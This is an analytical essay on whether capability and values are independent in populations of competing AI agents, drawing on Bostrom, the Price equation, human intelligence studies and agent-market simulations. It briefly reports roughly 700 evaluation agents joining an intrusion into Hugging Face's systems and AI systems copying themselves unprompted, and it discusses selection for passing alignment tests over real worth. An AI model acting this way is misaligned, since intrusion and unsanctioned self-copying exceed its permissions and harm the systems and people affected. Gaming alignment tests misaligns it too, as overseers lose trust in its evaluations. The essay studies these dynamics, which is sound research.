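# Are capability and values independent across a population of competing AI agents?

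## Background: intelligence, goals and populations of AI agents

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that the intelligence of a possible mind puts almost no limit on what it might want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. Once many AI agents exist and compete for work, a separate question is whether the more capable agents in actual use tend to have different values from the less capable ones.

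In a hypothetical market, a hundred AI models compete for office work, each starting with an equal share. Thirty refuse to deceive a third party for a user, even when a lie would close a sale, and the other seventy will lie on request. Over a few years, users switch to the models that do the work best, until a few strong models do nearly all of it. How much of the work now goes to models that refuse to deceive?

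If the scruple was equally common among strong and weak models, and it neither won nor lost them customers, thirty percent is still the best guess for its share among the winners, though with so few winners the actual share could differ a lot by chance. If the scruple was rarer among the strong models, its share probably falls, even if no user objected to it. If users leave because they dislike refusals, its share can fall for a reason unrelated to capability. Anyone who argues that competition will gradually erode the values people build into AI has to say which of these is happening.

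### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, on which each point represents a logically possible artificial agent. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the agent's goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. In the paper's deliberately odd examples, an AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The sand-counting AI might well seek money and boats too, but only as means to counting sand, and it would stop seeking them once they no longer helped.

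Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly as skill at planning, which lets him avoid the old objection that a truly rational being would see through a silly goal. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly without the ability to grasp them. The thesis also fits David Hume's view that belief never produces action without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. It would be enough for an agent to have some standing desire strong enough to override everything else. Readers who doubt that means-ends reasoning can be separated so cleanly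 from the rest of reason will find that the argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom allows exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may be unable to have complex goals, because storing them takes memory and because an agent may only really have a goal if the goal affects its decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. The first exception may matter more for current AI than its brief treatment in the paper suggests, because a rule like "never mislead anyone, even with true statements" takes some skill to apply, and a weak model may lack that skill. A footnote adds that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals need not be easy to build. Possibility is also a much weaker claim than statistical independence among the agents that exist.

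### Capability and values in actual agents

For existing agents, *capability* means how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of tasks, whatever the goals are. This is close to what Bostrom calls intelligence, but researchers can test it. *Values* are what an agent pursues or refuses to do for its own sake. Researchers cannot yet observe a model's values directly, so they infer them from its choices.

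Values in this sense are what an agent carries over from one task to the next, such as a refusal to lie. They differ from the goal of a particular task, such as fixing a bug, which changes when the agent gets a new task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, similarly distinguishes capabilities from "dispositions", which are character traits that affect how an agent pursues whatever goal a user assigns.

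The survey illustrates this with an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which groups of AI agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. Groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4 began around 70 percent and declined, and those running on Google's Gemini were often below 60 percent, although all three models started with similar capabilities. One game and three models are limited evidence about values in general, and cooperation in a game may reflect a judgement about which strategy works best. Still, the results are roughly what we would expect if the models had equal capability but different values. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that capability and values may not always be fully independent, because an agent might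 become habitually deceptive only after it has learned to deceive reliably.

### What the population consists of

The *population* is the set of AI systems in use at a given time, each weighted by how much people use it or how many copies run. In December 2026, a small number of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models, because few others can afford to. Each developer releases a family of models. Other people then fine-tune these models, where the developer permits it, by training them further on narrower material. A single version can run as thousands of separate agents at once, each with its own instructions and task.

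The fine-tuned layer is the easiest to study because much of it is public on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on the site into family trees. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Of Granite 3.1's eighteen direct children, five are fine-tuned versions and thirteen are quantizations, compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children.

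For the bottom layer, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, each in its own isolated computing environment. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, though investigators also found cases of refusal and restraint. If the agents ran on one model or a few closely related ones, their conduct is evidence about only those few models and does not amount to 1,200 independent observations of what AI agents value.

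A *lineage* is a line of models descended from one another, or from one developer's data and methods. Many copies of one model count as a single lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines lineage more strictly, as a tree with a pretrained model at the root in which every other model is fine-tuned from exactly one parent. That definition works for the Granite family but is too strict for the leading developers, who may train a new model from scratch and yet reuse most of the data and methods behind the old one. The broader definition places both models in the same lineage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many future agents will run on a small number of similar models if current trends continue, which would mean an enormous population with few lineages.

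### What plays the part of reproduction

Some AI models have more copies and successors than others, although models do not reproduce biologically. A model spreads when users adopt it or someone runs more copies of it. It also spreads, less visibly, when developers fine-tune it to make the next model, train the next model on its output or imitate its design.

Users' choices alone can change which AI agents are common in a population. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and give it a general direction. The assistants play games against one another, and users who do badly tend to copy the choices of users who do well. The mix of assistants shifts towards those that succeed, even though nobody trains a new model. The simulation shows where this kind of imitation leads, but does not predict how quickly a real market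 would get there.

*Fitness* is the rate at which a type of agent is copied, used or built upon, relative to other types. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish agents, and uses the word in much the same way, to mean the degree to which an AI system propagates.

Fitness here means the fitness of a type. Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, distinguishes this from the fitness of a particular individual, which depends on every accident of that individual's circumstances. For example, one copy of a model may run for years because an office forgot to replace it, which is little evidence of the model's fitness.

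The definition also includes a rate because organisms with the same number of offspring can reproduce at different speeds. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) illustrates this with two imaginary kinds of organism. Individuals of one kind split in two every day, and those of the other kind every second day. The faster kind takes over, although each parent of either kind has exactly two offspring. Likewise, if each model has one successor, a developer that releases successors twice as often may gain an advantage that doesn't show up in the number of successors per model.

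Different measures of fitness can also rank models differently. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Neither is an agent in the relevant sense, but the same split could easily occur among agents. One model might do most of the world's office work while another is the starting point for most new models.

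### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and Hermida and Okasha (2025) give a short modern version in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*: individuals in a population vary in some trait, differences in the trait are associated with differences in fitness, and offspring tend to inherit the trait from their parents. Neither these conditions nor the Price equation, which expresses the same ideas mathematically, refers to genes.

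AI agents vary, and they also inherit traits. Godfrey-Smith points out that inheritance requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Laufer and colleagues found this kind of resemblance among models on Hugging Face. They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than either was like the parent, which implies that changes between generations are fast and tend to go in the same direction. For example, fine-tuned models list fewer languages than their parents, and more often list only English. The comparison used the models' tags and documentation, so it gives no direct evidence on whether values pass from parent to child. The shared direction of the changes does not in itself prevent selection, which can act on variation that isn't random.

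It also matters little that people do most of the selecting, because the three conditions cover both human selection and selection by an open environment. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the line between natural and artificial selection. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The breeder scenario seems to fit most agents now in use better. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, though the three concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". *Evolvable AI needs operational risk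 thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes the distinction as useful but calls for measurable thresholds before regulators rely on it.

Lewontin's conditions do not specify who belongs to the population, which matters for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry reports this as a standing criticism, since claims about selection become arbitrary if one can draw the boundary anywhere. A sensible boundary here includes the systems that compete for the same work, so an image detector and a sales agent would belong to different populations, however many people download each.

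In the case of the hundred models, the hardest condition to establish is that the trait goes with differences in fitness. Godfrey-Smith applies the conditions to one trait at a time. Capability very likely meets all three, because users and developers prefer models that work. The scruple about lying varies between models, and successors may well inherit it, but it could still be *fitness-neutral*, making no difference to how fast a model spreads among models of equal capability. A rise or fall in its share would not settle this, because different rates of reproduction leave open whether the trait caused the difference, a general point made in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

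A type of agent can become more common through selection, because something about it makes it spread faster, or through *drift*, which is luck. If the competition were rerun, a type that had spread through selection would tend to do so again, but one that had spread through drift might well lose out to another.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced both on a small scale. Each population had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent works under. The agents did arithmetic for money. In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. A neutral version had no money. Each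 round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of others, also chosen at random.

Accuracy rose in the neutral runs too, from 38 to 67 percent. With ten runs that could be noise, or the rewording itself may have pushed prompts towards more careful working. The family trees are easier to interpret. No founder had a built-in advantage, yet only about seven of the twenty founding lineages were left at the end, and the largest had grown from a twentieth of the population to about a third. Hermida and Okasha note that chance matters more in small populations, and twenty is small. But the most capable AI agents of December 2026 may come from no more than twenty separate lineages, however many copies are running.

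## Possible combinations and statistical independence

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while statistical independence depends on how often each combination occurs in a particular population. Capability and values can be strongly correlated even in a population that contains every combination of the two.

### Every combination, unequal frequencies

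Suppose that fifty of the hundred models in the hypothetical market are strong and fifty are weak. As before, thirty refuse to deceive a third party and seventy will lie on request. Here are two ways to distribute the thirty between the strong and weak models.

| | Strong, refuses | Strong, will lie | Weak, refuses | Weak, will lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent population | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
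| Correlated population | 1 | 49 | 29 | 21 |

All four combinations exist in both populations, so both are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. In the independent population, 30 percent of the strong models and 30 percent of the weak ones refuse to lie, so knowing that a model is strong doesn't help predict whether it will lie. In the correlated population, 2 percent of the strong models and 58 percent of the weak ones refuse, and the correlation between strength and refusal is −0.61.

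The example with two levels and two values can be extended to more of each, which brings it closer to Bostrom's thesis about almost any level of intelligence and almost any goal. Suppose a thousand agents are spread evenly over ten levels of capability and have ten possible values, which could be ten steps in the share of its earnings an agent gives away. At level 1, ninety-one agents have value 1 and one agent has each of the other nine values. At level 2, ninety-one have value 2, and so on. All hundred combinations occur, yet the correlation is 0.9. Anyone who knows an agent's level can guess its value correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for someone who doesn't.

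Capability C and values V are independent when P(V = v | C = c) = P(V = v) for every level c and every value v. The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent with C = c and V = v could exist. It doesn't constrain the probabilities, some of which may be zero because some possible agents may never be built.

Statistical independence doesn't imply the orthogonality thesis either. If every existing agent refused to lie, refusal would be independent of capability simply because it didn't vary, even if some undiscovered law made intelligent liars impossible.

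The shares of strong and weak models that refuse will almost never match exactly, and finding 16 strong refusers and 14 weak ones would be little evidence against independence. Independence is more useful as a claim about the process that produces the models: if developers trained them all again, strong models would have no tendency to refuse more or less often than weak ones.

### Three readings of the thesis

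*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a post on an effective altruism forum, distinguishes three claims that people make using Bostrom's term "orthogonality thesis". The possibility claim is that almost any motivation could go with high intelligence, so an AI is not guaranteed to be benign. The evidential claim is that a strong relationship between intelligence and motivation is unlikely in practice. The independence claim is that the two are almost unrelated. According to the post, people tend to defend the possibility claim, which is nearly trivial, and then argue as if they had established one of the other two.

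The possibility claim gives very little support to the others. One commenter on the post, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, writes that engineers could in principle give a car any goal, but that this has almost no bearing on the goals cars will actually have.

If 95 percent of agents at every level of capability cared about people, capability and values would be independent, and a superintelligence picked at random would very probably care about people. In debates about AI risk, people combine the independence claim with the enormous number of possible goals and conclude that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly want something incompatible with human life. This follows only if the goals of actual AIs are spread more or less evenly over the possible ones.

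Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, accepts something like the independence claim for the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, which one could picture by listing every one-megabyte program and keeping the intelligent ones. He thinks an AI made by human programmers is much less likely to have a goal picked uniformly at random, because programmers do not choose algorithms that way. The post's author answers that a statistical relationship is hard to make sense of without actual instances. The author seems to be right for questions about competition, because only agents that exist can win customers.

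It is unclear how many readers take the orthogonality thesis to mean statistical independence. In a small poll for *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, 14 of 16 people answered that it implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" could mean that neither strictly implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility, but an early comment had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* guesses that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as independence.

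The orthogonality thesis is easy to misread as a claim about statistical independence because many statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Bostrom adds to the confusion when he refers in passing to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis".

The post also defines intelligence and motivation as correlated if an agent's intelligence predicts its motivations, and as converging if motivations become more predictable as intelligence rises. It defines them as independent if they have no relationship of any kind, or only a very weak one.

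In statistics, "correlation" usually has a narrower meaning, the tendency of two quantities to rise or fall together, and this measure can miss convergence. Suppose that equal numbers of weak agents give away none, half and all of their earnings, while every strong agent gives away half. The average is the same for both groups, so the correlation is zero. Capability and values are still not independent, because knowing that an agent is strong lets you predict exactly what it will give.

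Calculating a correlation between capability and values also requires ranking agents by their values, which in general have no natural order. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure, such as the amount an agent gives away. Even if that measure has zero correlation with capability, more capable agents might still lie more.

### What Armstrong argues for

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis at greater length than Bostrom, starting with human examples. Great scientists have been left-wing (Oppenheimer) and right-wing (von Neumann). Some were humanitarian, like Darwin, and a few did evil, like Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Armstrong takes this as a hint that intelligence and ethics are "varying independently of each other, to some extent", which sounds like a claim about frequencies.

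A few pages later he argues for a weaker thesis, that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The thesis covers only high intelligence because one can always make an agent less intelligent. He leaves aside whether an agent's goals vary freely with its intelligence "in any dynamical sense", which he thinks would be difficult to define.

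The arguments that follow are about whether particular combinations of capability and values can exist. For example, suppose someone could build an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Connecting it to a human-level AI with any given goal would produce a superintelligence with that goal. One such system would be enough to show that the combination is possible, however rare it was among the AIs in use.

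Armstrong mainly argues against a thesis he calls convergence, that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He finds this very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that convergence is a needlessly strong thesis to argue against, because superintelligences could have strongly correlated motivations, as humans arguably do, without all having one of a small set of goals.

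Armstrong makes a weaker claim about the AIs people will actually build. A specific team will build the first ones with specific methods, and will probably aim for a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence will not produce good goals by itself.

Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that a possible combination need not be easy to build. He also expects simple goals, like counting sand, to be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

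A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that the practical version of the thesis is obviously false, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. That difference alone does not rule out independence. If sand-counting were ten times easier to build in than kindness at every level of capability, we might expect ten sand-counters for every kind agent at each level, and knowing an agent's capability would not help predict its values. Independence fails only if the ratio changes with capability, as it might well for a complicated rule about honesty that weak models cannot apply.

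### Evidence from people

Humans are the only population of intelligent agents with a long historical record. Armstrong's list of scientists shows that intelligent people can have various values, but it doesn't include less intelligent people for comparison, so it can't be used to tell whether intelligence and values are correlated.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers an opposing anecdote. He treats the Second World War as a giant test of the orthogonality thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people. He concedes that the Nazis had professors, but calls them "mostly mediocrities", with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks that someone would normally have to work to make intelligence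 and goals diverge so far. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of orthogonality.

The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between them when each is written as a vector of deviations from its average. A correlation of zero corresponds to a right angle, 0.1 to about 84 degrees, and 0.3 to about 73 degrees.

The war is a poor test of whether capability and values are correlated. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists whatever their opinions, so which side a physicist worked for is weak evidence of that physicist's values. And if decent societies attract clever people, cleverness and decency can occur together without either causing the other. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) discusses the same anecdote and argues that it does not refute the orthogonality thesis. An agent may understand morality perfectly and still have no reason,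 given its present goal, to adopt a better one.

Psychologists have measured how intelligence relates to the "dark triad", three traits of people who exploit others: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with a total of 10,313 people. The average correlations with intelligence were between −0.05 and 0.03, which supports neither the idea that such people tend to be "evil geniuses" nor the idea that they manipulate others to make up for low intelligence. The paper warns that an average near zero can hide real relationships in particular groups. For example, Machiavellianism had a correlation with intelligence of 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other people.

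*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a larger review of 143 studies, found similar results. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence, while narcissism and Machiavellianism had no statistically significant correlation with it. The impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy accounted for the link, and superficial charm and manipulation seemed unrelated to intelligence.

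In one result that does not fit the rest of the review, Michels pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven data sets and found a correlation of −0.32, although most of the sets had separately shown about −0.1. Michels suggests that the people within each set may have been too alike for the pattern to show. Differences between groups can also produce a correlation in pooled data, for example if one sample comes from a prison and another from a university. Pooling data on AI models from different developers raises the same difficulty.

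Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies online, found correlations of −0.20 with narcissism and −0.24 with sadism among 701 people, but almost none with Machiavellianism. Questionnaires are weak evidence here because manipulative people have a motive to give flattering answers.

Records of what people do show a clearer pattern. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched intelligence test scores from military enlistment with official registers for 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men. People who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 41 percent more likely to give to charity, 30 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to have an eco-friendly car. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives almost the same figures for the final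 study.

Those percentages are relative increases, and the correlations behind them are smaller than the percentages may make them seem. Turnout in the election, which was for the European Parliament, was 45.5 percent, so the voting correlation is very roughly 0.27. The effects also shrink when Elinder and Erixson compare twins, who share a family and many or all of their genes. They fall to 26 percent for charity, 11 percent for voting and 13 percent for cars.

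The remaining association is still substantial, but values may not explain all of it. Elinder and Erixson do not claim that any of these behaviours is mainly prosocial, and remembering to vote in a low-profile election takes some organisation as well as public spirit. Among about 600 people who also answered survey questions, the more intelligent ones reported being more altruistic, which is a stronger hint that values play a part.

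Laboratory games make it easier to separate aims from skill. Some test only generosity, such as the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another who has no say. Elinder and Erixson cite nine studies of giving in games. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no association. *Social preferences and cognitive reflection* describes a study in which students with better maths scores were more generous and those with better grades were more selfish.

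Intelligence matters more when the same two people play repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. The more intelligent groups cooperated far more in the long run.

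*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, another study of the prisoner's dilemma, notes that the more intelligent groups cooperated no more than the others in the initial rounds, and that there was no significant difference when the game was less likely to continue. Proto and colleagues attribute the later gap in cooperation to better strategy and fewer lapses, such as taking two extra points now and losing a partner's cooperation later. A player who cooperates to earn more points may have the same goals as one who defects by mistake.

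Cooperation of this sort also depends on the partner. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less when they learned each other's intelligence, because the more intelligent players trusted weaker partners less.

Patience is hard to classify as a capability or a value because it is partly a preference and partly a skill at seeing consequences. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* (2026) cites several studies in which people with higher cognitive ability were more patient. But patience does not always come with restraint. In an experiment with fishers in Zanzibar, *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior* found that those who did better on a memory task were more patient and took more from a shared resource.

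The data on politics roughly fit Armstrong's example of left-wing and right-wing scientists. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, a meta-analysis covering 46,426 people, found a correlation of only 0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative economic views, though results varied greatly between studies.

### From people to AI models

Intelligence and values are probably not quite independent in humans, but most of the measured correlations are weak. There are several reasons not to expect the same correlations in AI.

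Bostrom describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" among possible minds. He gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem far apart to us although their brains are nearly identical. A weak correlation between capability and values among humans is therefore little evidence about agents that could differ far more in both.

The causes also differ between humans and AI models. Some of the human association comes from family background, as the drop in the voting figure among twins suggests. AI models have no families or school friends, and their developers can train the same base model to be scrupulous or to lie on request. However, today's language models learn from human writing and may pick up some human associations from it. Aaronson expects the objection that human analogies don't apply to a machine with one fixed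 goal, and replies that ChatGPT doesn't seem to have one. That is a fair reply to the paperclip story, but it doesn't show whether the human correlations carry over to AI, or even whether they would have the same sign.

Finally, the Swedish registers cover 1.2 million people, while the most capable AI agents may come from no more than twenty lineages. With twenty independent data points, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about 5% of the time. None of the human correlations above is that strong, so a study of twenty AI lineages would probably miss a correlation as strong as any of them.

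## When selection on capability changes values

In the hypothetical market, the scruple about lying could become less common because capable models tended to lack it, or because it drove customers away. Biologists developed a method for separating these two causes in animals, and it applies to AI agents with little change.

### The Price equation

In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) gave an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait. He wrote it for gene frequencies but meant the mathematics to cover selection in general, and used students taking a course as an example. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If the course does change IQs, a second term accounts for that.

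To apply the equation to AI agents, we give each agent a score v for the value in question. For a scruple, v can be 1 for agents that have it and 0 for those that don't, so the average score v̄ is the share of agents with the scruple. The agent's fitness, w, is measured as the amount of use its successors get in the next generation for each unit of use it gets now. (An agent that stays in service counts as its own successor.) Δv is the successors' average score minus the agent's own score. E stands for the average over the present generation, and w̄ for average fitness.

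In the next generation, each agent's successors have an average score of v + Δv and a weight proportional to w. The new average score is therefore E(w(v + Δv))/w̄. Subtracting the old average v̄ gives

change in v̄ = (E(wv) − w̄v̄)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄

The expression E(wv) − w̄v̄ is the covariance of w and v, so

change in v̄ = Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄

The covariance is positive if agents with higher scores tend to have higher fitness, and negative if they tend to have lower fitness. The second term is the average change in score from a model to its successors, with more weight on models that have more successors. Only relative fitness matters, because doubling every agent's w also doubles w̄.

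Price suggests picturing the first term as a graph of fitness against the trait, with the best-fitting straight line drawn through the points. Selection changes the trait's average in proportion to the line's slope, even if the line fits the points badly. He recommends that anyone with a theory about why dolphins play, or why deer shed their antlers every year, ask whether the line would really have a slope, because without one selection doesn't change the average. Someone who thinks competition will make AI agents less honest can apply the same test to a graph of fitness against honesty.

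*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) mentions Nowak and Highfield's complaint that the equation is a mere tautology, and the biologist Steven Frank's reply that this is a strength. The equation follows from arithmetic alone, so it can't show whether honest models lose customers. It is useful because it holds for any population and any cause of success, and shows which quantities need to be measured.

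Price's covariance also works when the causes of success are unknown. Robertson used a similar one in 1966, four years before Price, in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*. Farmers culled cows partly for low milk yield and partly for reasons that researchers knew little about. Robertson showed that one could still estimate the genetic gain in any trait from the covariance between the trait and relative survival across groups of offspring. Companies also drop AI models for reasons they may never record. Robertson added that cows would not necessarily live longer over the generations, even if longevity was heritable and under constant selection, because farmers largely decided when to cull them. Similarly, a developer might retire its models every year however good they became.

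The second term of the Price equation may be much larger for AI than for animals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AIs that design their own successors, which could differ greatly from their parents after one generation. In its simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor, and there is never any variation for selection to act on. All change therefore comes through the second term, and fitness can even decline towards zero.

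The neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues give a rough measure of this term. Accuracy rose in those runs too, so only part of its rise in the market that fined wrong answers is good evidence of selection. Agents in that market also wrote more over time, averaging 443 tokens (chunks of text) per task by the last round. But agents in the neutral runs reached an average of 383, and the difference was not statistically significant.

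### Two ways for selection to change a value

To isolate selection, suppose that successors always keep their parents' values, which makes the second term zero. Suppose also that fitness depends on capability c and value score v in a simple linear way:

w = a + b_c·c + b_v·v

Here b_c is the extra fitness from one more unit of capability when values stay the same, and b_v is the extra fitness from one more unit of the value when capability stays the same. The constant a has no covariance with anything, so

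Cov(w, v) = b_c·Cov(c, v) + b_v·Var(v)

The first part is indirect selection, in which a value spreads or declines because it is correlated with capability. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene spreads this way because it sits near a useful one. The second part is direct selection on the value itself, which requires only that agents differ in the value and that the difference affects their fitness.

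If capability and values are independent, Cov(c, v) is zero, which removes indirect selection on values but not direct selection. If values are fitness-neutral, b_v is zero, which removes only direct selection. Neither condition implies the other, so there are four cases.

| | Value is fitness-neutral | Value affects fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and value independent | Selection does not change the average value | The value spreads or declines through its own effect |
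| Capability and value correlated | The value changes along with capability, until capability stops varying | Both effects operate, and may reinforce or oppose each other |

Someone who wants to show that selection will leave values alone therefore has to establish both independence and fitness-neutrality. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis establishes neither.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of a hundred agents, fifty are highly capable, with a fitness of 2, and fifty are less capable, with a fitness of 1. Half of the hundred have a scruple, K.

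If K is equally common in both groups, 25 capable agents and 25 others have it. In the next generation, their successors account for 25 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 75 of the 150 units of use, so K stays at 50 percent.

Now suppose that 20 percent of the capable agents have K and 80 percent of the others do. The successors of agents with K account for 10 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 60 of the 150 units, or 40 percent. The equation gives the same answer, since Cov(w, v) is −0.15 and w̄ is 1.5, so the share changes by −0.10. K has no effect on an agent's fitness here, and its share falls only because it is rarer among the capable agents, which have higher fitness.

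Finally, suppose K is equally common in both groups but reduces fitness by 10 percent, to 1.8 for a capable agent and 0.9 for a less capable one. K's share falls to 47.4 percent in one generation.

| Generation | K independent and neutral | K rarer among capable agents, neutral | K independent, costs 10% of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 47.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 44.8% |
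| 5 | 50% | 21.8% | 37.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 20.1% | 25.9% |
| Long run | 50% | 20% | 0% |

Indirect selection reduces K's share faster at first, but the share stops falling at 20 percent, which was K's share among the capable agents at the start. By the tenth generation, those agents' successors account for 99.9 percent of all use. Capability then hardly varies, so K has almost no variation to correlate with. Direct selection keeps reducing K's share because K carries a 10 percent disadvantage however capable the agents are. From the fourteenth generation on, K is rarer under direct selection than under indirect selection.

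K stops declining at 20 percent only if capability stops varying, which is unrealistic when developers keep releasing better models. Suppose a second advance doubles the fitness of 20 percent of agents with K and 80 percent of the rest. K would then fall from 20 percent towards 5.9 percent. A neutral value can keep declining as long as each new group of leaders is less likely to have it than other agents.

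The two effects can also offset each other for a while. Suppose the correlation is reversed, so that 80 percent of the capable agents and 20 percent of the others have K, and K reduces fitness by a third. In the first generation, the benefit of being found in capable agents exactly offsets this penalty, and K stays at 50 percent. The benefit fades as the agents become equally capable, but the penalty remains, so K falls to 6.5 percent after ten generations. A value that stays equally common for a while in a competitive market may therefore still be at a disadvantage.

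### Indirect selection in simulations

Pilgrim and colleagues produced indirect selection with real language models. Besides the market that fined wrong answers, they ran one that charged agents for each token they wrote and did not penalise wrong answers. Average token use fell from 309 to 160 per task, as expected. Accuracy also fell, from 37 to 10 percent, although it had no effect on an agent's income. The experimenters never told the agents how they would be paid, so the agents could not have been gaming the market.

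Accuracy fell because models do sums better when they write out their working. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral runs alone, so selection had not created it. Prompts from the last rounds of the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy is a capability, and the experimenters chose the task because they already knew accuracy on it was linked to token use. The result is good evidence that the mechanism works in a population of AI agents, but it doesn't show whether any value correlates as strongly with something markets reward.

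*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a more abstract simulation that is closer to the question about values. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it really does. Models with better test results, which take the place of capability here, have more successors. A belief's real worth affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test score.

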